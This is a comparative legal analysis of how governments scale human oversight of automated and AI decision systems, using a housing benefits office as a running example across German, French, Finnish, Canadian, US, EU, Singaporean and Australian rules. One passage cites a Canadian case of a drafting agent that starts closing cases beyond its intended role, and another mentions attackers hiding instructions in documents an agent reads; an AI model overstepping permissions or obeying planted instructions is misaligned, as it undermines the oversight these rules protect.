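- Level 1, assistance. The system selects the relevant information for a task and ranks the factors that matter to the decision. The responsible employee decides whether to use the system at all, and whether to accept its result, reject it or run it again with new parameters.
- Level 2, delegation. The system handles a particular task permanently, and no employee has to start each case. It can optimise its method without human intervention and can decide alone in foreseeable situations. Staff can help when it runs into a problem.
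- Level 3, autonomous decision. The system also solves problems by itself and can decide without human support in situations that nobody foresaw.

A public body must assign every covered system to a level and declare that level in a separate statement. It should then use the level to judge risks and choose safeguards. No provision requires anyone outside the body to check the classification.

The line between levels 2 and 3 is hard to apply because most trained models return an answer for any input they can read, including one unlike anything in their training data. Suppose a claimant lives on a houseboat and pays a mooring fee instead of rent. If a benefits system processes her claim like any other, it has decided alone in a situation nobody foresaw. That is level 3 behaviour, even if the office meant the system to handle only routine cases. To keep the system at level 2, the office would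 need a way to detect unfamiliar claims and pass them to an official.

### What rises with the level

Section 9 states the idea that oversight should rise with autonomy almost literally. The higher a system's level, the more extensive the measures a public body must take to keep it controllable. The section lists six in particular:

- ensuring that human decisions always take priority
- methods for checking and tracing how the system reaches its decisions
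- rules on who has the authority and access rights to correct a decision
- ways to reduce the degree of automation
- a process for shutting the system off and taking over its work
- training that enables staff to control the technology

The six measures are the same for every level, and the list doesn't specify how much of each is required. A benefits office could train its staff for two hours at level 1 and two days at level 3, and nobody could tell from the statute whether that was enough. Two of the measures also repeat duties that already apply at every level, namely that officials may change a decision the technology made or largely prepared, and that a shut-off process must exist. The ministry responsible for IT could supply the missing quantities, because it may issue binding minimum standards on matters such as logging, emergency procedures and shut-off.

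Under the fourth measure, an office that lets its system issue decisions must be able to go back to having the system only draft them. This is harder than it sounds, because the office needs officials who still know how to decide a claim and have time to do it.

Other sections impose firmer duties, and a comparison shows how few of them depend on the level:

| Duty | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
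|---|---|---|---|
| Human supervision, with a named contact person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment before first training or use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process for shut-off and takeover by an employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice on each decision about the system's part in it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written or electronic decision is void if the notice is missing or incomplete | No | Yes | Yes |
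| Right to demand review by a person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Control measures under section 9 | Some | More | Most |

Levels 2 and 3 differ only in the duty in the last row, which is unquantified. In practice the statute has one firm threshold, between systems whose results an employee accepts or rejects and systems that work without that step. Arguing a system down from level 2 to level 1 would therefore do much more to avoid the strictest duties than arguing it down from level 3 to level 2.

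### Takeover, notice and the right to a person

An employee must take over a case if someone reports a problem, if the system cannot process the case for technical reasons, if its results do not serve their purpose even though it stayed within its parameters, or if the applicant points to "weighty" circumstances that count against automated processing. The draft required only "circumstances", and adding "weighty" was the committee's only change. A claimant whose former partner is still registered at her address may therefore have to show that this matters before an official will take her case. The office also judges what counts as weighty, which gives it more room to refuse.

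Each decision must carry a notice that discloses the algorithm, explains how far the office used it and names the automation level. At levels 2 and 3, the notice must also explain the right to human review, and a written or electronic decision is void if the notice is missing or incomplete. This penalty is severe because a void decision in German administrative law has no effect from the start, while a merely unlawful one normally stands until an authority or court sets it aside. The rule makes no exception for decisions in the claimant's favour, so a tenant whose grant letter lacks one required line could have no valid grant because of an office mistake she could hardly have noticed.

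The right to review is called the *KI-Rüge*, roughly an "AI objection". Anyone who receives a decision based on a level 2 or 3 system has one month to demand that a person check it and confirm, change or revoke it. Objecting is free and can be done in writing, electronically or by having an official at the authority write the objection down. If the objection is admissible and concerns a formal administrative decision, that decision is treated as never having been communicated. Only a person may issue the new one, and that person must also examine any preparatory information the system processed. This prevents the office from accepting a machine-made summary of the file as fact and having a person only sign the conclusion.

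The objection becomes inadmissible once someone has filed another formal remedy, and in cases of doubt the other remedy takes priority. A claimant who does not know the name of this procedure and simply writes "I object" may therefore end up in the ordinary one, for which this law does not guarantee a decision made only by a person.

Some uses are banned at every level. Public bodies may not use the technology to exercise direct force against people's lives or bodies, to assess someone's personality, work performance or emotional capacities, to predict criminality, or to identify people en masse by biometric features at assemblies or events. They also may not use it to issue an administrative decision that involves discretion or a margin of judgment. A decision that breaches these bans is void, and the body may not use information obtained directly or indirectly from the banned use.

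Much of the limit on what an office may automate comes from the ban on discretion rather than from the levels. A level 3 system may decide in unforeseen situations, but only where the law leaves one correct answer once the facts are settled. It may decide whether a claimant's income is below a limit, but usually not whether to waive repayment because of hardship. An office may not automate discretionary decisions, however carefully it supervises the system. The legislature thus scaled duties by autonomy only within the types of decision that it allowed to be automated.

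### Which systems the law covers

The law's definitions make self-learning part of its scope. A "data-driven information technology" is a service or application that uses methods such as neural networks and machine learning for a special task or complex question, and that "develops parameters of decision-making further without active intervention". Read strictly, this excludes every locked model. On that reading, a benefits office could use a locked model to refuse a thousand claims a week, and the law's notices and right to review would not apply.

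The drafters may not have intended to cover only systems that learn in use. Another section describes the technology more broadly, as automated procedures that independently compare or interpret data and weigh it using either their own earlier assessments or reference data and assessments supplied to them. A locked model trained on old decisions fits the second alternative well. The phrase about developing parameters could also refer to what happens during training. If it does, the levels apply to nearly all machine learning, rather than only to systems that learn in use.

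Learning is also part of the levels, because a level 2 system can optimise its own method. The text does not explain where to put a system that learns constantly but only advises. It fits level 1 if an employee decides whether to use it and whether to accept each result. But the benefits office's ranking tool runs every night without anyone starting it, which matches level 2. Even at level 2, a claimant could demand human review only if the decision was "based on" the tool, and the office would reply that an official had read her file and decided. She could answer that the ranking had kept her file at the bottom of the queue for three months, but that is a complaint about delay, and the right to review applies only to decisions.

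Several duties limit how a system may learn, whatever its level of automation. If a system changes in an unwanted or unauthorised way, the public body must be able to return to a version that works as intended or restore the intended behaviour by entering additional parameters. An office whose system learns during use therefore probably needs to keep earlier versions and have a way to notice when the current one goes wrong. The body must also document where its data came from, who supplied it, and when and in what context it was collected. It may train on personal data only if effective training by other means would take disproportionate effort, and it must normally pseudonymise that data first by replacing names and similar identifiers. The project team can handle these duties for a model trained once, but a ranking tool that learns from each day's claims would have to meet them every day.

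A public body carries out the impact assessment before it first trains or uses the technology, and no provision requires a new one after each change. Bodies must regularly check that they are complying with the law, but the text does not specify how often.

### Four years in use and the 2026 bill

The law requires the state government to study its effects with scientific support and report to parliament within four years of the date it took effect, so the first report was due in spring 2026. Such a report could show how many systems agencies had placed at each level, how often people demanded a human decision, and how often the human reached a different result. These figures would be direct evidence on whether setting duties by degree of autonomy works.

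In March 2026, Schleswig-Holstein's state government (Landesregierung) introduced a bill to speed up digitalisation, the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (2026). Article 7 would rename the IT-Einsatz-Gesetz the Künstliche-Intelligenz-Einsatz-Gesetz, or AI Deployment Act. The government says many people remained unaware of the rules under the old name, which it calls problematic because administrations increasingly use AI. It gives no figures and does not say whether it means officials, citizens or both. If officials did not know the law, some may have issued decisions without the required notice, and those decisions would be void.

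Article 7 would give the law a new name, which could help with that, but would make few other changes. It would add a sentence saying that the law supplements the European Union's AI Act, whose oversight article applies to high-risk systems. The government reasons that administrative procedure and organisation need additional state rules because the EU regulation extends only as far as the EU's powers. The three levels, the section 9 measures and the right to review would stay the same. The definition of the technology covered would also stay the same, although the new title would use the term "artificial intelligence systems". An official looking up the rules for a chatbot built on a supplier's locked language model would still have to work out whether that model "develops parameters" without intervention.

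Other parts of the bill promote automation, and its stated aims include fully digital processes. The new e-government act it contains would apply the AI law's general principles, including human oversight and the priority of human action, to digital administration more widely. If the bill works as planned, more decisions will pass through automated systems, while the duties for each level of automation will stay as they were in 2022.

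Critics have concentrated on other parts of the bill. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag (2026) debated it at first reading on 19 March and then referred it to committee. In the debate, the SSW's speaker warned of implementation problems, missing funds and people being excluded (Nitsch, 2026, *Bei der Digitalisierung müssen alle mitgenommen werden*). The digital rights group Digitalcourage objects mainly to a compulsory online account for dealing with authorities and to looser rules on data sharing between them. D64, a digital policy association, welcomes much of the bill. Its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (2026) makes only one complaint about AI, which is that a ban on reusing data from central state services would also prevent reuse of what AI services produce. Neither group comments on the automation levels or the right to review.

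Digitalcourage's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (2026) points out that automated retrieval of personal data between authorities has so far been the exception and would become the rule. It concludes that the existing safeguards would no longer be enough, and calls for compulsory spot checks and an online overview showing people who has retrieved their data. Under this argument, oversight should increase as officials use an automated process more routinely, even if each use is no more autonomous than before. The three levels do not measure how routinely a system is used, so a level 2 system that decides ten cases a year carries the same firm duties as one that decides a hundred thousand.

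It is unclear whether the bill has become law. On 23 September 2026, n-tv's *Digitales Bürgerkonto ab 2028* (2026) reported that the account is to become compulsory from 2028 and that welfare associations still had questions about it. That could describe either a pending bill or an adopted one that takes effect later.

### The French bar on rules that revise themselves

In 2018 the French parliament amended the country's data protection act to let public bodies make more of their individual decisions by automated processing alone. A group of senators challenged the amendment before the Constitutional Council, which can review a statute before it takes effect.

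The senators argued that an administration that relied entirely on an algorithm would give up its duty to assess each person's situation. They also objected that self-learning algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so the administration might not know which rules had produced a decision. They said the administration would, in effect, be handing over its power to make rules.

The Council upheld the amendment in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018 (paragraphs 65 to 72), but read strict conditions into it. On the point about rule-making, it said that the algorithm may assess a person's situation only by rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the processing) has defined in advance. The amendment did not allow decisions without a legal basis or under any rules other than the law in force.

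The Council then listed the safeguards. The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person concerned can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. The administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if a protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works. The person can appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The person can also go to court. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

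Under the amended act, the controller must have command of the algorithm and of how it changes, so that it can explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the processing was applied to her. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the controller may not be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision.

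The duty to explain decisions may not justify requiring validation of a system's revisions. A benefits office with online learning could save each night's version of its model and later show exactly which one refused a claim. It might be able to explain the refusal even though nobody had approved that version before it was used. Another office could test and approve a large neural network every January and still be unable to explain in detail why it refused someone. The Council's conditions exclude the first system because its revisions were not validated, and the second because its decisions cannot be explained in detail. Validation does address the senators' other worry better than explanation does, because it ensures that someone with legal responsibility has adopted the rule before it is applied.

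The decision bars uncontrolled revision but not machine learning itself. Scheduled retraining is allowed if the controller examines and approves each new version, but online learning without a check is not. The decision does not settle whether an office could validate a whole class of future updates at once, for example by approving limits on how the model may change.

Later rulings have dealt with algorithms that only assist decisions. In April 2020, in decision 2020-834 QPC, the Council considered the algorithms that French universities use to help sort applications. It noted that a university may not base its decision on an applicant exclusively on an algorithm, so it did not need to consider the bar. It required universities to publish, after the admissions round, the criteria they had used and the extent to which they had used algorithms.

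In May 2023, in decision 2023-850 DC, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law allowing experimental camera software for the Paris Olympics. The software alerted staff to events such as abandoned objects or unusual crowd movements, and its output could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. The Council still counted it in the law's favour that people would keep permanent control over the software's development, use and possible changes. This was one reason for upholding a particular law, not a general rule for advisory systems, but it suggests that the Council does not consider self-revision harmless just because a human makes the final decision.

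### Bars on discretion and on learned rules

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated administrative decisions if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. The section refers only to "automatic devices" and does not distinguish a decision tree from a self-learning model. Schleswig-Holstein later included the same limit on discretion in its list of bans.

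Social benefits have a separate rule, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which lets an authority fully automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must still consider significant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. The rule does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. It depends on a person or a system detecting that a case is unusual, as does Schleswig-Holstein's line between foreseeable and unforeseen situations, and so has the same difficulty.

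Finland is stricter about how the rule is made. Since 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority decide a matter automatically if nothing in it calls for case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The automated step must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance, based on the applicable law. On that wording, a rule that a model has learned from past decisions does not qualify, even if the authority locks the model and tests it thoroughly. This rules out machine learning in the decision itself, which the French bar does not do, since it excludes only unvalidated changes.

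That makes the Finnish rule the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can read a system's rules and ask who wrote them. But it also prevents a Finnish authority from using a locked model to decide ambiguous cases, even if strong evidence showed that the model was more accurate than any set of written rules.

### A learning system that only advises

The four designs give different answers for a system that learns and issues decisions, but similar ones for a system that learns and advises:

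| Rule | Learning system that issues decisions by itself | Learning system that only advises |
|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | Allowed where there is no discretion; the claimant can demand human review | General duties apply; no special right to review at level 1 |
| France | Barred unless the controller checks and validates its changes | Outside the bar; duties to inform still apply |
| Germany, section 35a | Allowed if a legal provision permits it and there is no discretion | Outside the rule |
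| Finland | Barred, because people must write the rules in advance | Outside the rules on automated decisions |

In three of the four, the rule on automation stops applying once an official takes the decision. This makes sense if officials examine what the system gives them, which experiments and field studies can test. It also gives agencies an easy way around the rule. A French benefits office whose self-learning system could not lawfully refuse claims could have the system draft the refusals and an official sign them. Formally, the decision would no longer rest solely on the algorithm, and the model could go on changing every night without validation.

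European data protection law may limit when a public body can treat a system's output as advice. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant credit. The case concerned private lending, but the regulation the court interpreted also binds public bodies. An office whose officials almost never depart from the system's drafts would struggle to argue that the drafts were only advice.

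French law also offers some protection here. When an algorithm contributes to a decision about an individual, that person can ask how much and in what way it contributed, which data it processed, and which parameters and weightings it applied to them. If the system learns every night, an accurate answer again depends on a record of the version used on the day of the decision.

Schleswig-Holstein's law sets the most extensive duties for the advisory system, if it covers the system at all. The provisions that apply at every level would require the ranking tool to have an impact assessment, a named contact person, a shut-off process and a way to return it to an earlier version or to its intended behaviour. The law ties the right to human review to the higher levels, so that right would apply only if the office classified the tool as level 2 and a claimant could show that the decision in her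 case was based on it.

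## Government rules that set oversight by impact, and new guidance for AI agents

Most of the European rules on automated decisions do not apply to a system if an official signs off on its decisions. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, by contrast, applies to systems that help an official decide as well as to systems that decide alone. It sets duties by impact level, which ranks a system by how much harm its decisions could do.

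According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that shows an officer a score, summary or recommendation at any point in the process. It also covers sorting applications by criteria that a machine worked out, but not sorting them by age or province, because the law leaves officials no judgment to make. The directive would therefore cover the benefits office's ranking tool, even though officials decide every claim. It would not cover a program that refused everyone whose income exceeded a limit fixed in regulations, even if it sent the refusals without an official's involvement.

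### How Canada calculates an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that a department completes when it starts designing a system. The department completes it again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what the developers built, and then publishes the results. The questionnaire contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points, and questions about effects on people, including how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, account for 52. The rest concern the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

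Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department does to reduce the risks, such as keeping audit trails or consulting the people affected. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

Suppose the benefits system scores 95 risk points. That is 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the office also earns 62 mitigation points, the system's score falls to 81, or 48%, which puts it at Level II.

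| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Brief, reversible | Short-term, probably reversible | Ongoing, hard to reverse | Permanent, irreversible |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |

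The Canadian government amended the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft for the amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), has the same requirements on human involvement and the number of reviewers as the 2023 version of the directive.

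The 2023 version required departments to give people no notice at Level I, a plain-language notice at Level II, and both a plain-language notice and published documentation at the two higher levels. The draft requires a notice at every level, and at the higher ones the notice must direct people to a published explanation of how the system works. Above Level I, the draft also requires departments to explain to anyone refused a benefit the main factors behind the refusal and how officers used the system's output.

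Higher-impact systems also need more senior approval. A department's most senior civil servant must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve a Level IV system. The 2023 version required no such approval at Levels I and II, but the draft requires it from the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme.

### How firm the Canadian threshold is

In Canada's rules, the line between Levels II and III matters most, because a person must make every final decision at Level III and above. That threshold depends on a score that combines several kinds of risk. Schleswig-Holstein's law also has one firm threshold, but it depends on how the system works.

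A system that received all 52 points for effects on people and none for anything else would score 31% and be rated Level II, where it could decide alone. A real benefits system would also score points in other areas, since it would at least handle personal data. But even with all 52 points for effects on people, it would need about 35 points from those other areas to reach Level III. A harmful system could therefore stay below the threshold partly because its data were well organised.

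The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is a poor rule for software from outside suppliers. One question is whether the algorithm will learn as people use it, and a department that does not know gets the same score as one that has confirmed it will not.

The mitigation discount is easier to defend, because it gives departments a reason to prepare well. But it can allow a system to refuse claims without a person's involvement because the department has adopted measures that help mainly after a refusal, such as an audit trail. A claimant can use the trail in an appeal, but she has to go without the money until then.

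Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so peer review is an important check on their answers. Under the 2024 draft, reviewers would examine the questionnaire and its supporting documents as well as the system. The draft also removes the earlier option of publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. A contractor with relevant expertise can serve as the reviewer, which is practical but means the department pays the person who checks its work.

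The draft would also make departments record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use them to correct problems. These records could show whether a system rated Level II was rated correctly. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that the directive is inadequate for advanced AI and calls for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. It cites nuclear power and aviation as models. A safety case would require the department to show that its system is safe, whereas the questionnaire lets it proceed once it has calculated its score and met the requirements for the resulting level.

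### High-impact AI in the United States

The US government uses one category, high-impact AI, instead of four levels. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects (Mondaq, *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*). It remains high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

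The phrase "principal basis" makes the rule depend on a system's influence on the decision as well as on the stakes. The rule would probably cover a system whose drafts officials nearly always sign. It is less clear whether the rule covers the ranking tool, because the office could say that an official decided on the file, as it could under Schleswig-Holstein's right to review.

OMB's rules require agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs badly until it complies, and to give up the system altogether if they cannot reduce the risks properly. Canada mainly responds to high stakes by giving the final decision to a person. OMB's rules do not assume that an official can correct a bad system's output case by case, but they do require staff who can still do the work, as Schleswig-Holstein's rules on taking over from a system do.

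### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024), which covers both the public and private sectors, classifies systems by stakes first and autonomy second. It starts with a list of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. A system that does only a narrow preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk class unless it profiles people, as a tool that scores individual claimants probably does.

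For systems in that class, Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider, the company or public body that develops the system, must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the organisation using it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* describes this duty as going further than EU data protection law.

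Article 14 contains no scale of autonomy and no rule for combining the three factors, so a provider has to judge how much more oversight a system needs when it issues refusals than when it drafts them. Two providers could reasonably reach different answers. The article's only numerical requirement covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work. This requirement depends on how the system is used and applies at any level of autonomy.

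The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A benefits office needs to check the amended Act before relying on either set of dates.

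The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight for processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter oversight elsewhere. It adds that how well oversight works depends on its design and implementation, which is easy to overlook in a rule about how much oversight to require.

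### Guidance for agents in 2026

To assign an impact level, an office must be able to describe in advance the decision a system will make or support. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so the office may not know beforehand which records it will open or which letters it will send. In 2026 several governments issued guidance to deal with this, which made autonomy a factor in the rules again.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in May, describes four levels of autonomy using the example of arranging a meeting. At Level 1, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitation. At Level 2, it drafts the invitation for approval. At Level 3, it schedules the meeting under delegated permissions and tells the user afterwards. At Level 4, it also monitors calendars for changes and reschedules within set limits. The guide warns that risk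 generally rises with autonomy.

However, its main rule on human approval does not refer to these levels. Designers should include a human confirmation step whenever an agent's action changes something in another system, for instance by sending, publishing, approving or spending, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is "trivially reversible". A Level 4 scheduler could therefore move a meeting without confirmation, while an agent with much less freedom would need confirmation before paying a claim.

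This fits poorly with the directive, which lets a conventional program at Level II refuse a benefit with no person involved. Under the guide, an agent issuing the same refusal should wait for confirmation. One reason for the difference is that an agent plans its own steps and uses tools, so a small mistake can quickly turn into a mass email or a bulk change to records. Offices should also plan for tired reviewers, keep logs that the agent cannot alter, and occasionally have experts do the agent's work by hand for comparison.

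Singapore started with a framework for every organisation that uses agents. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates what an agent can do from how freely it decides. An agent's action-space consists of the systems it can reach and what it may do there, such as only reading a database or also writing to it. Its autonomy depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent that follows a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its judgment.

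IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' scale into four kinds of human involvement. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time. In the third, the person's approval is needed only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, nobody approves anything while the agent works, though someone may audit it later.

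IMDA's guidance bases the level of oversight on three factors together: the range of actions an agent can take, whether those actions can be reversed, and how autonomous the agent is. The May 2026 version adds the system's complexity and its use of third-party products. IMDA recommends that organisations require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale, and recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, which would help identify, for example, a reviewer who approves each refusal in two seconds.

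On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency announced guidance for government agencies, an addendum to the government's AI technical standard. The agency said that different uses require different levels of control (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Sensitive actions such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications need prior approval, and irreversible or high-risk actions need a way for people to intervene. Under the guidance, agencies also may not move beyond early design or experiments until they have assessed their data as fit for the agent's level of autonomy.

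The Australian text is inconsistent about the least supervised agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's requirements tell agencies to keep a human in the loop or on the loop, but its background material also lists a "human-out-of-the-loop" mode, in which people only audit periodically and sample actions afterwards. An agency that wanted to let an agent send routine reminders overnight could cite the background material as permission, even though an auditor could object under the requirements.

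Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are more cautious in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, which is also aimed at governments. PAI Platform's *Agentic AI cyber guidance* (2026) summarises their advice as never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Whether an office should use an agent at all therefore depends on the permissions the agent would have and the stakes of the task. Taken literally, the advice rules out an agent that reads claimants' payslips. The Australian addendum, issued about a month later, allows agents to work on entitlements with prior approval. The difference is probably due to the cyber agencies' concern with attackers, who could hide instructions in a document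 that the agent reads.

Britain and the United States both took part in the joint guidance, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency participating for the United States. For US agencies, M-25-21's high-impact test also applies to an agent's decisions, so oversight still depends on the stakes. The UK government has a general AI playbook and a note on agents, *AI Insights Integrated Agents*, in which it observes that people can now build agents that handle repetitive tasks with very high autonomy, and that such agents need careful design.

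### Senior review, certificates and liability

The US military provides the clearest example of autonomy triggering senior review. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, are exempt from this review.

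Autonomy is useful for sorting weapons because nearly all of them have high stakes, and senior officials would have far too much to review if every potentially lethal system went to them. The directive's requirements also depend on context. It exempts some operator-supervised autonomous weapons used to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, where a person could not respond fast enough. The stakes of benefits systems vary much more, so autonomy alone would sort them less well.

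Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would apply their scale before an agent goes into use. An independent body would evaluate the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its capabilities and environment. A benefits office could then refuse to buy an agent that was not certified for the level the office wanted. This would spare small offices a technical evaluation they could not do themselves. But a certificate for paying suppliers would be little guide to how an agent would handle housing benefit, so the certifier would also have to assess the stakes. The certificate would also be much less useful if the agent changed afterwards.

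A policy brief from interface, a European technology policy think tank, would shift liability from the user to the developer as an agent's level of autonomy rises. The reasoning is that whoever controls an agent's actions should pay for the damage, and a user who only observes has little control. The shift would also give developers a reason not to build more autonomy than they can make safe.

This is harder to apply in government, where the claimant may be the agent's user although she chose neither the agent nor its autonomy level, and the office sets permissions that the developer may never see. If the developer recommended requiring approval for each refusal but the office lets the agent issue refusals without it, the developer should not have to pay. Under the Canadian guide, by contrast, a designated human owner inside government is always accountable, even when the agent acts autonomously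 within its permissions. The two approaches are compatible if the claimant can always claim against the office and the autonomy level affects only how the office and the developer divide the cost.

### The case for each trigger

If a wrongful refusal costs a claimant her home, the harm is the same whether or not an official signed the letter. This is the main reason to set oversight by stakes, and why Canada's directive covers systems that only advise officials. But stakes measure how bad an error could be, not how it would happen or who could catch it. Officials might notice the bad drafts produced by a drafting tool with a hidden fault, whereas an autonomous system with the same fault might send a thousand letters before anyone looks. The two systems need different checks even though the stakes for each claimant are the same.

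A rule based on stakes can also be too quick to require a human decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering that the combination has problems of its own. Canada's rule for Levels III and IV is open to this objection. The 2024 draft partly answers it by requiring that people review the system's recommendations for accuracy and be able to override them, but neither requirement gives officials more time for each file.

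Autonomy is a better guide to where checks should go, because each step a system takes alone removes a chance for the office to notice an error before it affects someone. However, a highly autonomous system can be harmless, like the meeting scheduler. A rule based only on autonomy also has the same loophole as the French ban, since an office can add someone who only signs off on the system's decisions.

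Permissions have a practical advantage over both because an inspector can read a list of databases and actions in an afternoon, and the list still applies if the agent's behaviour changes. But it is hard to know what a permission includes. In one of the Canadian guide's illustrative cases, an agent that should only draft replies starts closing people's cases, because some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. Limiting permissions also does little to prevent bad judgment within them, since an agent that can recommend refusals but not issue them can still recommend the wrong ones.

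An office can let an agent take reversible actions without prior review and save its reviewers for actions that can't be undone. Reversibility is therefore the most efficient trigger for review when staff are scarce. But this works only if someone notices errors in time and the office also counts consequences outside its own software, such as a lost tenancy.

These arguments support using stakes to decide how much protection a claimant needs, and autonomy and permissions to decide which checks can provide it. Reversibility belongs mostly with stakes, because it affects how much harm an error does. Article 14 permits this division but does not require it. None of this proves that the resulting checks work, and no government has published a comparison of similar offices that used different triggers.

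### The benefits office in Canada and Singapore

The two sets of rules give different results for the four versions of the housing benefit system. Canada's result depends on the questionnaire, so the table includes both plausible levels. The table is based on the assumption that the system makes judgments about claims instead of only applying fixed limits.

| What the system does | Canada, Level II | Canada, Level III | Singapore |
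|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks files | Directive applies; no approval of each ranking | Same, and an official decides each claim | Probably outside the framework, unless an agent does the ranking |
| Drafts decisions | Allowed | Allowed if an official makes the final decision | If an agent drafts them, a person approves each one |
| Issues decisions | Allowed, with quality checks and overrides | Not allowed | If an agent issues them, approval for refusals; small grants could go out and face audit later |
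| Handles the whole case as an agent | Directive allows it; the guide recommends confirmation before letters and payments | Agent may prepare the case, but an official decides | Approval for refusals and large payments; limits on tools and data |

At Level II, the Canadian directive sets almost the same requirements for the last three versions. Each needs at least one peer reviewer and an explanation with every refusal. Only the separate guide on agents adds a check for the most autonomous version. Under IMDA's framework, the office would have to reconsider approvals, access and monitoring each time it gave the agent more to do.

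Each country is stricter in some cases. Singapore's framework would have a person approve a refusal that Canada's directive, at Level II, lets a program send alone. Canada is stricter on grants at Level III. A Canadian official would have to make the final decision even on a simple grant that nobody would dispute, so the tenant would wait for her money until someone was free, while an office in Singapore could pay it at once. But the Canadian claimant benefits from a directive her government must follow, whereas IMDA can only recommend its approvals.

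IMDA's framework focuses on agents built on generative AI, so it would probably not cover the ranking tool, a conventional model that only sorts files, but Canada's directive would. The Government of Canada has assessed a similar tool, a machine-learning model that prioritises employment insurance cases, whose safeguards include random manual spot checks. Similar checks in the benefits office could also find errors in files that the model had wrongly put at the bottom.

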